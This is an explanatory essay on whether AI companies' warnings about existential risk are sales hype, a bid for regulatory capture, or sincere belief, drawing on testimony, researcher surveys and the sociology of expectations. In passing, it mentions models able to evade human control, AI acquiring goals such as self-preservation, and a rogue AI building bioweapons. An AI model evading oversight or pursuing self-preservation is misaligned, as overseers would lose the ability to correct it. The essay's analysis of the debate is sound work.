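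Altman also did little to frighten the senators when he had the chance. Blumenthal read out Altman's old remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and asked for his biggest nightmare. Altman began with jobs, which he expected to improve, and described GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature". *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), the written version, opens with AI's "tremendous possibilities for humanity".

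The third witness, Christina Montgomery of IBM, resisted the idea of a new agency. IBM wanted the government to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. It could easily have afforded a licence, so size alone does not make a company want one. But IBM was not a leader in building the most powerful models, so it had less to gain from restrictions on who could build them.

When Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, he said that the country just needed to keep doing what had worked for so long. Fortune (2025) called this "worlds away" from his testimony two years earlier, when the senators had mainly wanted to discuss safety and regulation. If he had asked for licences in 2023 to shut out competitors, it is odd that he dropped the subject before getting them. He may have decided that a new government would never grant them or that OpenAI no longer needed the protection,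 or he may have become less worried. The change suggests that his enthusiasm for regulation depended partly on his audience.

### Who makes the charge, and on what evidence

Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and teacher, states as fact in a Halloween letter, The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, that companies training large models have pushed governments to place heavy burdens on competitors, including open-source ones. He doesn't name the companies. His most specific example is a conflict of interest involving a prominent backer of SB-1047, a proposed Californian law on AI safety. He uses it to show how new rules could help a business that sells compliance services, so the beneficiary would not be a frontier company.

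Ng also describes how people might come to exaggerate without planning to. Someone gives a mild warning, gets attention and praise, and gives a stronger one. After a few rounds the person feels obliged to stay consistent. Ng accepts that any particular person's motives are hard to guess, and says he prefers to argue about what a policy would do.

Yann LeCun became one of the best-known proponents of the charge of regulatory capture while he worked at Meta, which had its own reasons to oppose limits on open models. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* quotes him making a different charge, comparing "AI doomism" to an apocalyptic religion. Both charges can be true of different people, but it is hard to see how one person could fervently believe the warnings and also be faking that belief to win a market.

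Senator Ted Cruz and JD Vance have both advanced versions of the argument. Vance speculated in a speech that AI companies asking for regulation might simply want to crush their future competitors, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. He was warning that excessive rules could kill a young industry.

On 14 October 2025, Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, was more specific in a reply to a post by Jack Clark of Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and held it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging start-ups. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reported both remarks.

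Sacks has since repeated the accusation, and according to Fortune (2026) he has also said that Anthropic supports state laws in order to bring in "Woke AI" by the back door. Unlike Andreessen and Ng, he names a company and something it did. That makes his charge easier to check, but a company's support for a law does not show that the law would hurt start-ups. To establish that, one has to check whom the law covers. The "Woke AI" accusation also implies a different motive from the first, since a company may want a law for political reasons even if it brings no commercial advantage.

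In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast co-hosted by Sacks that several people he trusted had told him Amodei had said Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Sacks called this "hubristic" and again spoke of capture, according to Fortune (2026). The remark is second-hand, and even if Amodei made it, it concerns how successful he expects Anthropic to be, not how he expects it to succeed.

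Amodei replied on X. According to Fortune's (2026) summary, he rejected the idea that people must choose between regulation that leads to capture and concentrated power, and wide distribution of AI, including open models. He also acknowledged problems of trust. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* reasonably argues that someone with so much money at stake in AI should expect scepticism when he calls for aggressive regulation. The article also says it "seems likely" that the rules would entrench Anthropic, but that depends on what the rules contain.

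In his posts of 14 September 2026, Trump says he expects strong rules to bankrupt the AI companies, which contradicts the charge of regulatory capture that people sometimes attribute to him. Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres* quotes him as saying that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. He also linked the people asking for guardrails to warnings about climate change, which he calls another hoax.

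Most of these critics would lose something if strict rules passed. Andreessen and Sacks invest in technology companies, and Ng describes himself as strongly in favour of open source. They may well know better than most people what compliance would cost a small developer, but that gives them no special knowledge of why Amodei or Altman asked for rules.

### The donors behind the institutes

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies how people talk about technology, puts less of the blame on the companies. Writing in Techdirt in 2023, she accused Altman of using apocalyptic language to market OpenAI's products, but her harshest criticism was of people whose product, in her view, is the panic itself. They included Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has spent decades warning that AI could kill everyone, and Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology.

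*Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, her later article for Freethink, traces the fear to two overlapping movements. The rationality movement, which grew up around Yudkowsky's writing and the online forum LessWrong, tries to improve how people reason. Effective altruism tries to direct charity where it will do the most good, which by some calculations means preventing human extinction, even if it is unlikely. Weiss-Blatt says three rich men funded the spread of hundreds of organizations devoted to AI's existential risks: Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook; Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype; and Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange collapsed in 2022 and who later went to prison for fraud.

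She estimates that effective altruists have donated hundreds of millions of dollars to AI safety, including money for think tanks, research grants and scholarships. Some of the donors' money has funded policy fellowships. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, with funding from Moskovitz's philanthropic organization, Open Philanthropy, has placed fellows who work on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies. Someone who helps a senator write a bill may affect regulation more than a frightening headline does, and voters are less likely to know who paid for that help.

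In Techdirt, Weiss-Blatt writes that a $10 million donation from Musk in 2015 launched the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, but the institute had existed since 2014. She also writes that the Musk Foundation gave 3.5 million euros of the institute's 4 million euro budget for 2021, making Musk by far its biggest donor. In Freethink, she reports that the institute received more than half a billion dollars in cryptocurrency that year. Both figures can be right only if the budget excluded the cryptocurrency gift. If the gift is counted, Musk was a minor donor in 2021. The cryptocurrency came from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, who is not one of the three main funders she names.

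Her account makes it harder to blame the companies for the fear. Freethink quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, as writing in 2024 that ideas from the forum had heavily influenced the leadership of at least four of the five biggest AI developers. Habryka had an interest in saying so, but if he is even roughly right, the fear spread from the rationality movement to the companies. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which the movement regards as one of its main organizations, in 2000, fifteen years before OpenAI existed.

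Paying for a cause does not show that the donor is insincere. It would be strange to spend a fortune on a danger one thought imaginary unless the spending brought some other reward. The three funders Weiss-Blatt names may have had such a reward, because they all also invested in Anthropic, and rules that protected the company could have made those investments more valuable. But Tallinn and Moskovitz were funding work on AI risk before Anthropic began in 2021, so the investments cannot explain why they started.

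The same goes for the staff of the institutes, who Andreessen says are paid to be doomers. People who already fear AI are the most likely to apply for such jobs, though a salary may make it harder for them to change their minds later, as it may for anyone who works on one side of an argument. Even so, Weiss-Blatt is right to advise journalists to ask who is giving a warning, which ideas shaped it and who pays for the person's work. Readers can use the answers without deciding that anybody is lying.

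### Where the two cynical views conflict

Fear of AI could both win favourable rules and advertise a product, and Ng lists both among the incentives for alarm. But the claim that companies use fear to win favourable rules conflicts with the distraction argument. Calo and Kayser-Bril think AI companies talk about catastrophe to avoid regulation, while Sacks and Andreessen think they do it to bring regulation about.

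One way to reconcile them is that companies may ask for distant rules to avoid immediate ones. Part of Altman's testimony fits this: he told Senator Mazie Hirono that his licensing scheme was for far more powerful systems that might follow, perhaps after a long time, rather than for what current models could do. A company that asks for such rules could look eager for regulation without having to obey much of it soon. At the same hearing, Montgomery warned against failing to hold companies accountable for the harm they were already causing.

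Companies' public statements cannot show which theory is right, because each theory can explain a frightening speech. The theories differ on which laws the companies will support when they lobby.

| Proposed law | If fear is a way to avoid rules | If fear is a way to burden rivals | If the fear is sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costly rules for every developer | Oppose | Support | Support only if they think small models are dangerous too |
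| Costly rules for the largest developers only | Oppose | Usually oppose | Support |
| Voluntary promises in place of binding rules | Support | Oppose | Oppose, or accept as a first step |

The middle row is less decisive than it looks, because a company that feared one fast-growing challenger might accept a rule for large developers if the challenger was about to become one. Different companies may also belong in different columns, and a company may move between columns as its position changes. The best evidence would come from the amendments companies seek. A company that wanted protection from competitors would try to remove exemptions for start-ups and open-source developers, whereas one that feared only the most powerful models would have no reason to object to those exemptions.

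## The case that the alarm is independent of the industry

The sales-pitch and regulatory-capture arguments don't depend on AI companies having invented the fear of AI. Many people still believe the companies invented it, which exasperates those who were worried before the companies existed. Katja Grace, who has run surveys of AI researchers since 2016, recalls in *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies* that someone even condescendingly told her that they had.

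Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer the same suspicion in *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, on the website of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say that researchers with no corporate incentives, themselves included, gave warnings years before the companies began, and that many people who warn about AI today have no company to promote either.

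### Warnings from before the companies

The mathematician Alan Turing predicted in a 1951 talk that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, and that we should expect them to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. Another mathematician, Norbert Wiener, warned in *Science* in 1960 that if we cannot interfere with a machine once it is running, we had better be sure we gave it the purpose we really want. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good wrote that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, and so would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

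The computer industry's best-known reply to Wiener came later in 1960, when Arthur Samuel of IBM, whose program had learned to play draughts, published a refutation in the same journal. He argued that a machine has no will of its own. One engineer does not speak for an industry, but if the alarm had started in the industry, we would expect him to have supported Wiener.

Not all of these early writers were warning of danger. Good opened his paper by saying that human survival depended on building such a machine early, and it was not until 1998 that he wrote that he suspected "survival" should be "extinction". Their work shows that the idea of such a machine is old, but not necessarily that the fear of it is.

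The fear is easier to find from the 1990s onwards. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and the end of the human era soon afterwards. He subtitled his essay "How to Survive in the Post-Human Era" and presented it at a symposium in March 1993, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Yudkowsky's institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), started in 2000 to build advanced AI, and changed course as he came to worry about what he was trying to build. At Oxford, Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005 to study threats to humanity. In a passage from *Superintelligence* (2014) quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he argued that a machine with a goal unrelated to people could have a use for the atoms they are made of, so humanity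 might quickly become extinct.

### The people Grace met

Grace's account of her own involvement begins in 2008. The table sets some of it beside the founding dates of the three frontier companies.

| Year | Grace and the people around her | Company founded |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | She tries to contact Yudkowsky for a better account of why worrying about AI is a good plan | |
| 2009 | She stays for a few months with people who worry about AI, and finds about twenty of them in the area south of San Francisco | |
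| 2010 | She is back at university | DeepMind |
| 2013 | She works at MIRI for a semester | |
| 2014 | She co-founds the research project AI Impacts and runs an online reading group on *Superintelligence* | |
| 2015 | She attends the Future of Life Institute's first conference | OpenAI |
| 2016 | She leads her first survey of AI researchers | |
| 2019 | Someone tries to get GPT-2 to name her house | |
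| 2021 | | Anthropic |

This is one participant's memoir, but anyone can check the founding dates. People had organized their lives around the danger from AI before any of the three companies existed. In 2014 Grace studied how earlier scientists had tried to prepare for the risks of atomic physics and genetic engineering. Most people around her thought the risks from AI were at least a decade away, and they disagreed about whether it was futile to start working on them so early.

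The public was already interested in the idea five years before ChatGPT came out, when Grace's 2016 survey was, by one measure, the 16th most discussed paper of 2017. A sceptic may still say that the idea became famous only when rich companies took it up, since the group in this account was only twenty people in California, too few to frighten the public. That objection has some merit, because the two statements of 2023 followed the success of ChatGPT.

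Yudkowsky and Soares say they told Altman and Musk, before the two men co-founded OpenAI, that the idea seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger. They also say they advised Amodei, before he joined OpenAI, against his push to make AI systems ever larger. If their account is right, the founders heard the warning from outsiders and went ahead, which is the reverse of the claim that the alarm began within the industry. This contact also means that "independent" describes the alarm's origin better than it describes the relations between the two groups since.

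### What AI researchers answer when asked

Most AI researchers do not run companies, so their opinions are another check on whether the alarm is only a corporate message. In 2016 Grace's team asked them how likely it was that the outcome of advanced AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". The median answer was 5 percent, when OpenAI was a new non-profit with nothing to sell. In an earlier poll by Müller and Bostrom (2016), *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, experts had put the odds at about one in three, but that figure covered "bad" outcomes as well as "extremely bad" ones.

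The survey grew much larger in October 2023, when 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues took part, 15 percent of those the team could reach. In one version of the extinction question, 1,321 respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. Their median answer was 5 percent and their mean was 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the question, gave such outcomes at least a 10 percent chance.

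AI Impacts ran its newest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The Hungarian business site Portfolio reports the details in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The team wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 answers (a 10 percent response rate) and analysed 1,580 after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. On the same general question about extinction or disempowerment, the median answer had doubled to 10 percent and the mean was 18.3 percent. Across three versions of the question, 51 percent of respondents put the chance at 10 percent or more, and 26 percent put it at 25 percent or more.

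The AI Impacts survey probably under-represents staff of frontier companies, because those companies publish less and less at the venues from which it drew its sample. This makes the survey less useful for getting the best-informed forecast, but more useful for finding out whether people outside the companies are worried.

The respondents were not campaigning for a halt to AI development. When asked which pace would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34 percent chose a faster one and 34 percent a slower one.

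### Objections to the surveys

People who already worry about AI may be more willing to answer the AI Impacts survey. Selection can greatly affect the results: a slightly altered version of the extinction question produced a mean estimate of 50.5 percent among attendees at a public event on the subject at Harvard. *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, an article in Scientific American, also criticizes the question's framing and connects the survey with effective altruism.

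Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and that 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end of the survey. Few people therefore left when the word "extinction" appeared. Only about 10 percent said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had given the subject little or no thought still gave a median estimate of 5 percent.

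That last result rebuts the charge that a committed minority produced the figure, but if people who have hardly thought about a question give the same number as everyone else, the number may not mean much. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute asked people for the odds of human extinction by 2100. They gave a median of 5 percent when they answered in percentages, and a figure about 750,000 times smaller when they answered in the form "1 in X". Grace's team tested several wordings and got similar answers, but every wording asked for a percentage. A median of 5 percent may therefore mean little more than "unlikely but possible". The quarter of respondents who chose 25 percent or more in 2024 are harder to explain away.

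### The survey that found little concern about extinction

O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London suspected that a few powerful voices dominated the public debate. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, they surveyed more than 4,000 researchers to find out whether they shared the concerns of those voices. The survey's open question, "What worries you most about AI?", received 3,718 answers, which Karanam describes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*.

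Only 3.4 percent of respondents named existential risk, fewer than the 5.1 percent who were worried about hype. Malicious use came first with 10.6 percent, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. Adding those who named the control of AI or human disempowerment to the existential risk group brings its total to 8.4 percent at most. Karanam calls the result a corrective to media hype about existential risk.

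Grace, whose own survey competes with this one, points out that this survey had a response rate of 4 percent and that its authors excluded about a fifth of the completed responses. But the two surveys' results differ less than their headlines suggest. A researcher can put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent and still name fake news as the biggest worry, because fake news is already here. Grace's respondents rank the dangers in much the same way. In the 2024 survey, 83 percent thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46 percent thought so of a powerful AI with badly set goals.

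The London result counts against the claim that AI researchers as a body are terrified. It doesn't support the claim that companies invented the fear, though it suggests that if companies have been trying to spread it among researchers, they have had little success. Karanam suggests that talk of existential risk grew out of "a niche, Silicon Valley ideology". That describes some of the people Grace met in 2009, but Turing, Wiener and Good worked far from Silicon Valley.

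Other recent surveys use different definitions of disaster, so nobody should average them with these:

- For Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts answered anonymously over three rounds, reading one another's reasons in between. They gave a 21.5 percent chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause catastrophic harm within five years, but "catastrophic" included a loss of $100 billion. An Australian bank paid for the study.
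- The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), asked a panel in May and June 2026 about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. The median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2 percent if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and 10 percent if it progresses rapidly.
- The website Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in October 2026. Some 30 percent found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), yet almost half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. In what appears to be the same survey, more than half wanted to slow or stop the most advanced work, as Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*.

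### Company staff and academics compared

People who work in the industry are mostly no more alarmed than academics. If the alarm were a company message, we would expect them to be more alarmed. In Grace's 2023 survey, both groups gave median estimates of at least 5 percent. In the London survey, about the same share of each group named existential risk.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found that people working in industry were slightly less worried about catastrophic risks from AI than academics were. The survey went to 1,090 people with training or publications in the field, and 111 replied. On a five-point scale of agreement that these risks are generally overstated, people in industry averaged 3.57, academics 3.27 and AI safety specialists 1.57. Only about 18 respondents worked in industry, so the gap between industry and academia could easily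 be chance. The gap between the safety specialists and everyone else is too large for that, and it suggests that alarm depends more on a person's speciality than on their employer.

About 77 percent of Field's respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that the risks are overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. These respondents might side with a critic who accuses AI leaders of exaggerating a real danger, though Field did not ask who was overstating the risks.

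Frontier companies are only part of the industry, and views there may differ from those at other firms. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical than the frontier staff that it would lead to explosive growth.

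Some people who have worked at frontier AI companies give very high odds of disaster. The non-profit Palisade Research has published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, put the chance of human extinction at about half, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Palisade admits that the sample is not representative, because it found people through its own contacts and safety teams are over-represented.

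Frontier staff may be more alarmed because they see unreleased models, because worried people apply for those jobs, or because they have absorbed the company's view of its own importance. The interviews cannot distinguish between these explanations. When marketing came up, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged people to be suspicious of her, since a laboratory pays her.

### Hinton, Bengio and the rewards of attention

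Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are the most prominent people who warn about AI without running an AI company. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks. In September 2026 he told the BBC that a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", but added that nobody knows how to estimate it. Bengio told Canada's House of Commons in March that models able to evade human control were "on the horizon". IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) reports both remarks.

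Hinton and Bengio are weaker evidence of where the alarm came from than their fame suggests, because both began to sound it publicly only around 2023, when the companies were already rich. Bengio says he used to think the AI he warns about was decades or centuries away and now thinks it may be a few years away. The companies' products may well have changed his mind, which is different from their publicity changing it. Hinton is also not fully independent of the industry, since he worked for Google for a decade and his former student Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI.

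A cynic can add that academics gain from alarm too. It brings them headlines, invitations from parliaments and research money, and Yudkowsky and Soares have a book to sell and an institute that depends on donations. These incentives are a fair reason to watch for exaggeration, and Andrew Ng's account of how speakers strengthen mild warnings when audiences applaud applies to academics as well as executives.

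A desire for attention doesn't explain well why these particular people are worried. Hinton and Bengio had already won the Turing Award, and reporters would have quoted them just as eagerly on how AI will cure disease. LeCun, who disagrees with them, gets plenty of attention too. Some of those who left the companies also risked money. Daniel Kokotajlo was prepared to give up millions of dollars' worth of OpenAI shares to be free to criticize the company. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he insisted that the fear was not a marketing stunt.

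Other people who take the danger seriously have no obvious reason to help AI companies. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that many of the experts who signed the 2023 statement on extinction are independent of the industry. Yudkowsky and Soares cite Lina Khan, a critic of the large technology companies who in 2023 headed the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices competition. She called herself an optimist and put the chance that AI will kill us all at "maybe, like, 15 percent".

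### Using a fear that somebody else started

The dates refute the claim that the companies invented the risk, but they don't show why an executive repeats the warning today. One of Grace's readers made this point in a comment under her post. The reader answered "Obviously not" to the question of whether the companies invented the risk to sell their products, but could not immediately rule out that they were using it for that purpose.

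Another reader agreed with Calo that a warning can promote AI without sounding like a boast. The reader argued that people seldom hold beliefs that are very bad for their finances, so if the heads of all three big laboratories talk about the danger, talking about it is probably less inconvenient than it looks. The reader conceded an innocent explanation, that people who expect AI to be momentous are the most likely to found AI companies. The executives might also be trying to recruit researchers who worry about safety.

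Yudkowsky and Soares think some cynicism about AI executives is justified, and accuse them of being two-faced. But they believe that the companies routinely play down the danger, and that the public hears too little alarm from them.

The surveys allow a rough check on whether Amodei exaggerates the risk to sell Claude. He has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilization at 10 to 25 percent, and Bengio, who has no frontier company, said 20 percent in 2023, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). About half of the researchers in the 2024 survey gave at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or something comparable, and a quarter gave at least 25 percent. The questions differ in wording, and Amodei could believe his number and still be strategic about when he mentions it. But a critic who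 says he inflated it has to explain why so many people who don't sell Claude give similar figures.

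## The case that a warning can be sincere and still sell

When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, he wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" and that this was not a marketing stunt. Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, answered that a warning can be both alarmist and advertising, and that even if the risk is real, the alarm Coxon and Amodei express helps to sell the technology, "intentional or not". A reader of Grace's *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies* raised the same possibility by asking whether companies use a fear they did not invent.

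On this view nobody has to be lying, so proof that AI leaders mean what they say would not refute it.

Serazio thinks the warnings help to win over the public as well as investors. He argues that investors' bets on AI pay off only if people adopt it throughout their work and private lives, which they will do only if it seems powerful enough to "kill us all". But when he studied more than seventy television commercials for AI, he found milder themes, such as efficiency and empowering entrepreneurs. In the commercials he describes, AI organizes a book club, writes a child's fan letter and helps with a eulogy. Companies therefore seem to sell convenience when they advertise to households, which may mean that fear works better on investors and large businesses than on ordinary users.

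Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* agrees that many people in Silicon Valley sincerely fear AI, but denies that their warnings are marketing. It argues that the warnings encourage politicians to pause data centre construction just when the companies need to grow and sell shares, which would make them "a massive failure" as marketing. Serazio could accept all of that. The same warning can persuade an investor that AI is powerful and that a government may restrict it. The company gains only if the added faith in its product is worth more than the added risk of restrictions.

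### How "criti-hype" changed its meaning

Lee Vinsel coined "criti-hype" in his 2021 essay *You're Doing It Wrong* to describe "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". He was criticising writers, academics and film-makers outside the companies.

One of Vinsel's examples was Shoshana Zuboff's book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), which argues that companies such as Google and Facebook use records of people's behaviour to predict and steer what they do next. Another was *The Social Dilemma* (2020), a Netflix documentary in which former technology workers warn that social media manipulates its users. In its acted scenes, men in a control room play the algorithms that keep a teenager on his phone. Vinsel thought both the book and the film credited the companies with a power over people's minds that nobody had shown they had. The film's warning could help Facebook sell advertisements,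 because an advertiser who believed it would expect them to work.

The journalist Joseph Bernstein made a similar point about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that some critics held responsible for Brexit and Donald Trump's victory in 2016. He wrote that their alarm "supports Facebook's sales pitch". In 2023 Techdirt quoted him and applied the same reasoning to OpenAI's warnings about its own products, arguing that "the paranoia is the marketing".

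The meaning of "criti-hype" shifted in the same way. Vice's podcast episode *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, prompted by Vinsel's essay, used the word for people's talk of doom "when they're selling something". In September 2026 Richard Seymour wrote in Jacobin that an industry claiming its own product could wipe out humanity was exactly what the word meant. By October Jones was defining it as "the use of hyperbolic self-criticism to promote the power of tech".

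Vinsel defines criti-hype by what the criticism does, so a critic who hates Facebook can produce it by accident. Jones's definition includes a purpose, so calling Coxon's resignation criti-hype in Jones's sense assumes a motive for it. Seymour avoids this assumption by applying the word to the industry while accepting that Coxon and his former colleague Evan Hubinger speak in good faith.

On either definition, critics still have to show that the danger is inflated. Seymour tries to do this by arguing that a language model has no more goals than a thermostat does. In his view, researchers call a regularity in its behaviour a goal, then treat that goal as a real cause that could give rise to other goals, such as self-preservation. Whether or not he is right, his argument doesn't depend on anyone making money from AI. Jones, despite his mockery, thinks a rogue AI could pose a serious risk by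 building bioweapons or attacking critical infrastructure.

### What predictions do before they come true

Sociologists have studied how predictions attract money and attention regardless of whether the forecasters are honest. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, propose looking "at" the future instead of "into" it. They ask how people use a forecast in the present to raise money, coordinate their work and cope with uncertainty, and set aside whether it is right.

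Their case study is xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs and tissues into people. In the early 1990s, new ways of altering animals' genes seemed likely to stop the human body from rejecting animal organs, and one British company expected to begin clinical trials in 1996. Brown and Michael later interviewed people who had been close to the field. A researcher remembered heart surgeons talking as if everyone would automatically get a pig's heart at fifty. A kidney surgeon said a prominent scientist with a "monocular view" had raised expectations too high and a drug company had believed him. A government regulator recalled that the supervisory committee included a transplant surgeon but no neurologist, because everyone expected whole organs to be transplanted first.

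The prediction led to the money and the committee, and none of these people described a fraud. Enthusiasm collapsed when the body turned out to have further defences against foreign organs. The hope was decades early but not simply false, since surgeons in Boston transplanted a pig's kidney into a living patient in 2024.

The interviews also show how easily a sincere person can repeat the mistake. The kidney surgeon described the disappointment, then predicted that stem cells would advance quickly because they did not go "against basic biology". A biotechnology researcher expected stem cells to meet the same obstacles and attributed the optimism to the need to raise money, saying "the pressure is to hype".

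Brown and Michael suggest that confidence depends partly on how close a person is to the research. People in the laboratory see experiments fail and tend to be cautious. People who rely on the results without producing them are more confident, while outsiders who object to the technology are also doubtful. A scientist who starts a company may be full of doubt in the laboratory and certain in the market. Brown and Michael see no "necessary or felt contradiction" in this. An AI executive could likewise worry about catastrophe in an essay and promise growth to shareholders without consciously deceiving either audience.

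The practice can still do harm. Brown and Michael point out that entrepreneurs gain as soon as the share price rises, while investors, patients and policymakers usually suffer if the promise fails.

Most of this research concerns promises, and it is less certain that threats work the same way. Alvial-Palavicino (2015), in *The Future as Practice*, argues that people feel urgency about the future whether others present it as an opportunity or a threat. Tutton (2011), in *Promising pessimism*, found that three biotechnology companies described bleak futures alongside hopeful ones in their filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. But the companies were describing failures and financial losses, and they had a legal reason to do so, since investors who have read a warning find it harder to sue. The filings show that a company can raise money while describing a bleak future, but not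 that the description helps it raise money.

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, claims that fear helps sustain the excitement about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. He calls this excitement "deep hype" because the promises are so vast and distant that nobody can check them now. Ordinary hype fades when a product disappoints, but deep hype can go on attracting investment. He thinks fear contributes by holding people's attention and by letting technology leaders pose as humanity's guardians.

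He cites the funding round of up to $40 billion that OpenAI announced in 2025 as evidence of how much money AGI attracts. However, he studied public statements and documents, which cannot show whether investors paid because they were frightened or because they wanted a share of ChatGPT's income. He also places the 2023 pause letter six days after Altman's Senate testimony, but it came out almost two months before. His broader argument assumes that AGI isn't technically feasible, but the sociology of expectations does not depend on this.

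People who study hype disagree about how much intentions matter. Hendrix (2026), in *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype*, interviewed Belsunces Gonçalves and Jascha Bareis, who helped to found a research group on the subject, and the investigative journalist Marché Arends. Bareis said that "you cannot hype alone" and wondered whether everyone who spreads hype knows their part in it. Arends preferred to treat hype as a tool that powerful people use for control, to find out who is accountable for the harm. Arends's approach requires evidence of what particular people intended, which Bareis does not need to explain how hype spreads.

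### Why honest founders might hold convenient beliefs

Two ordinary processes could produce executives who sincerely believe something that also suits their business.

People who expect AI to transform the world have a much stronger reason to start an AI company than people who don't, and they can also more easily imagine AI causing a catastrophe. We would therefore expect founders to be unusually alarmed even if nobody lied and running a company changed nobody's mind. Statisticians call this a selection effect. It need not extend to everyone in the industry. In the surveys, industry researchers were mostly no more alarmed than academics, but most of those researchers never started a company to build superhuman AI.

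Salon (2024) describes such a selection effect critically, charging that nobody has done more to speed up the race to AGI than the people who say it may doom humanity. Some helped found the companies or provided early funding, while others wrote the books and organized the conferences that made the idea popular. If so, many of them were worried before they had anything to sell. Alexander makes a similar point in defense of the companies' leaders, who he says gave the same warnings before they had AI companies.

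A person who fears AI may still have reasons to build it. Smith (2026), in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, compares the AI companies to a door-to-door salesman whose microwave cooks dinner perfectly, paralyses the family and has a 2 to 25 percent chance of destroying the human race. The familiar reason for making such a product anyway is that somebody else will if you don't. Smith suggests another, the hope that AI will make you immortal if it doesn't kill you. Someone with that hope may accept a gamble that most people would refuse, and can still be sincere about the odds.

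Motivated reasoning is the habit of testing welcome conclusions less strictly than unwelcome ones. It differs from lying because the person believes the conclusion. On its own, it should make AI executives less afraid, since "my product may kill everyone" is an unwelcome thought for someone who sells it. One of Grace's readers suggested that the executives may know too much about the technology to reason themselves out of their fear.

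It suits the founder much better to believe that AI will be immensely powerful, that competitors will build it regardless, and that his own company is the most careful. Together, these beliefs make fear a reason to keep building. Seymour notes that such fears were part of the justification for founding OpenAI as a competitor to DeepMind. If motivated reasoning has misled AI leaders, it has probably influenced their confidence that they should be the ones to build AI more than their fear of it.

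The dates of a leader's statements can help distinguish selection from motivated reasoning. Under selection, the fear should predate the company and stay fairly steady, whereas motivated reasoning should make beliefs drift as interests change. For instance, a danger might seem more manageable once there is a product to sell.

### Whether "hype" explains enough

In *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, Blix and Glimmer think critics spend too much effort exposing exaggeration, including by calling talk of doom advertising. They define hype as a promise that an AI tool can do something it can't. Proving the promise false does not explain why people want the tool or what they do with it.

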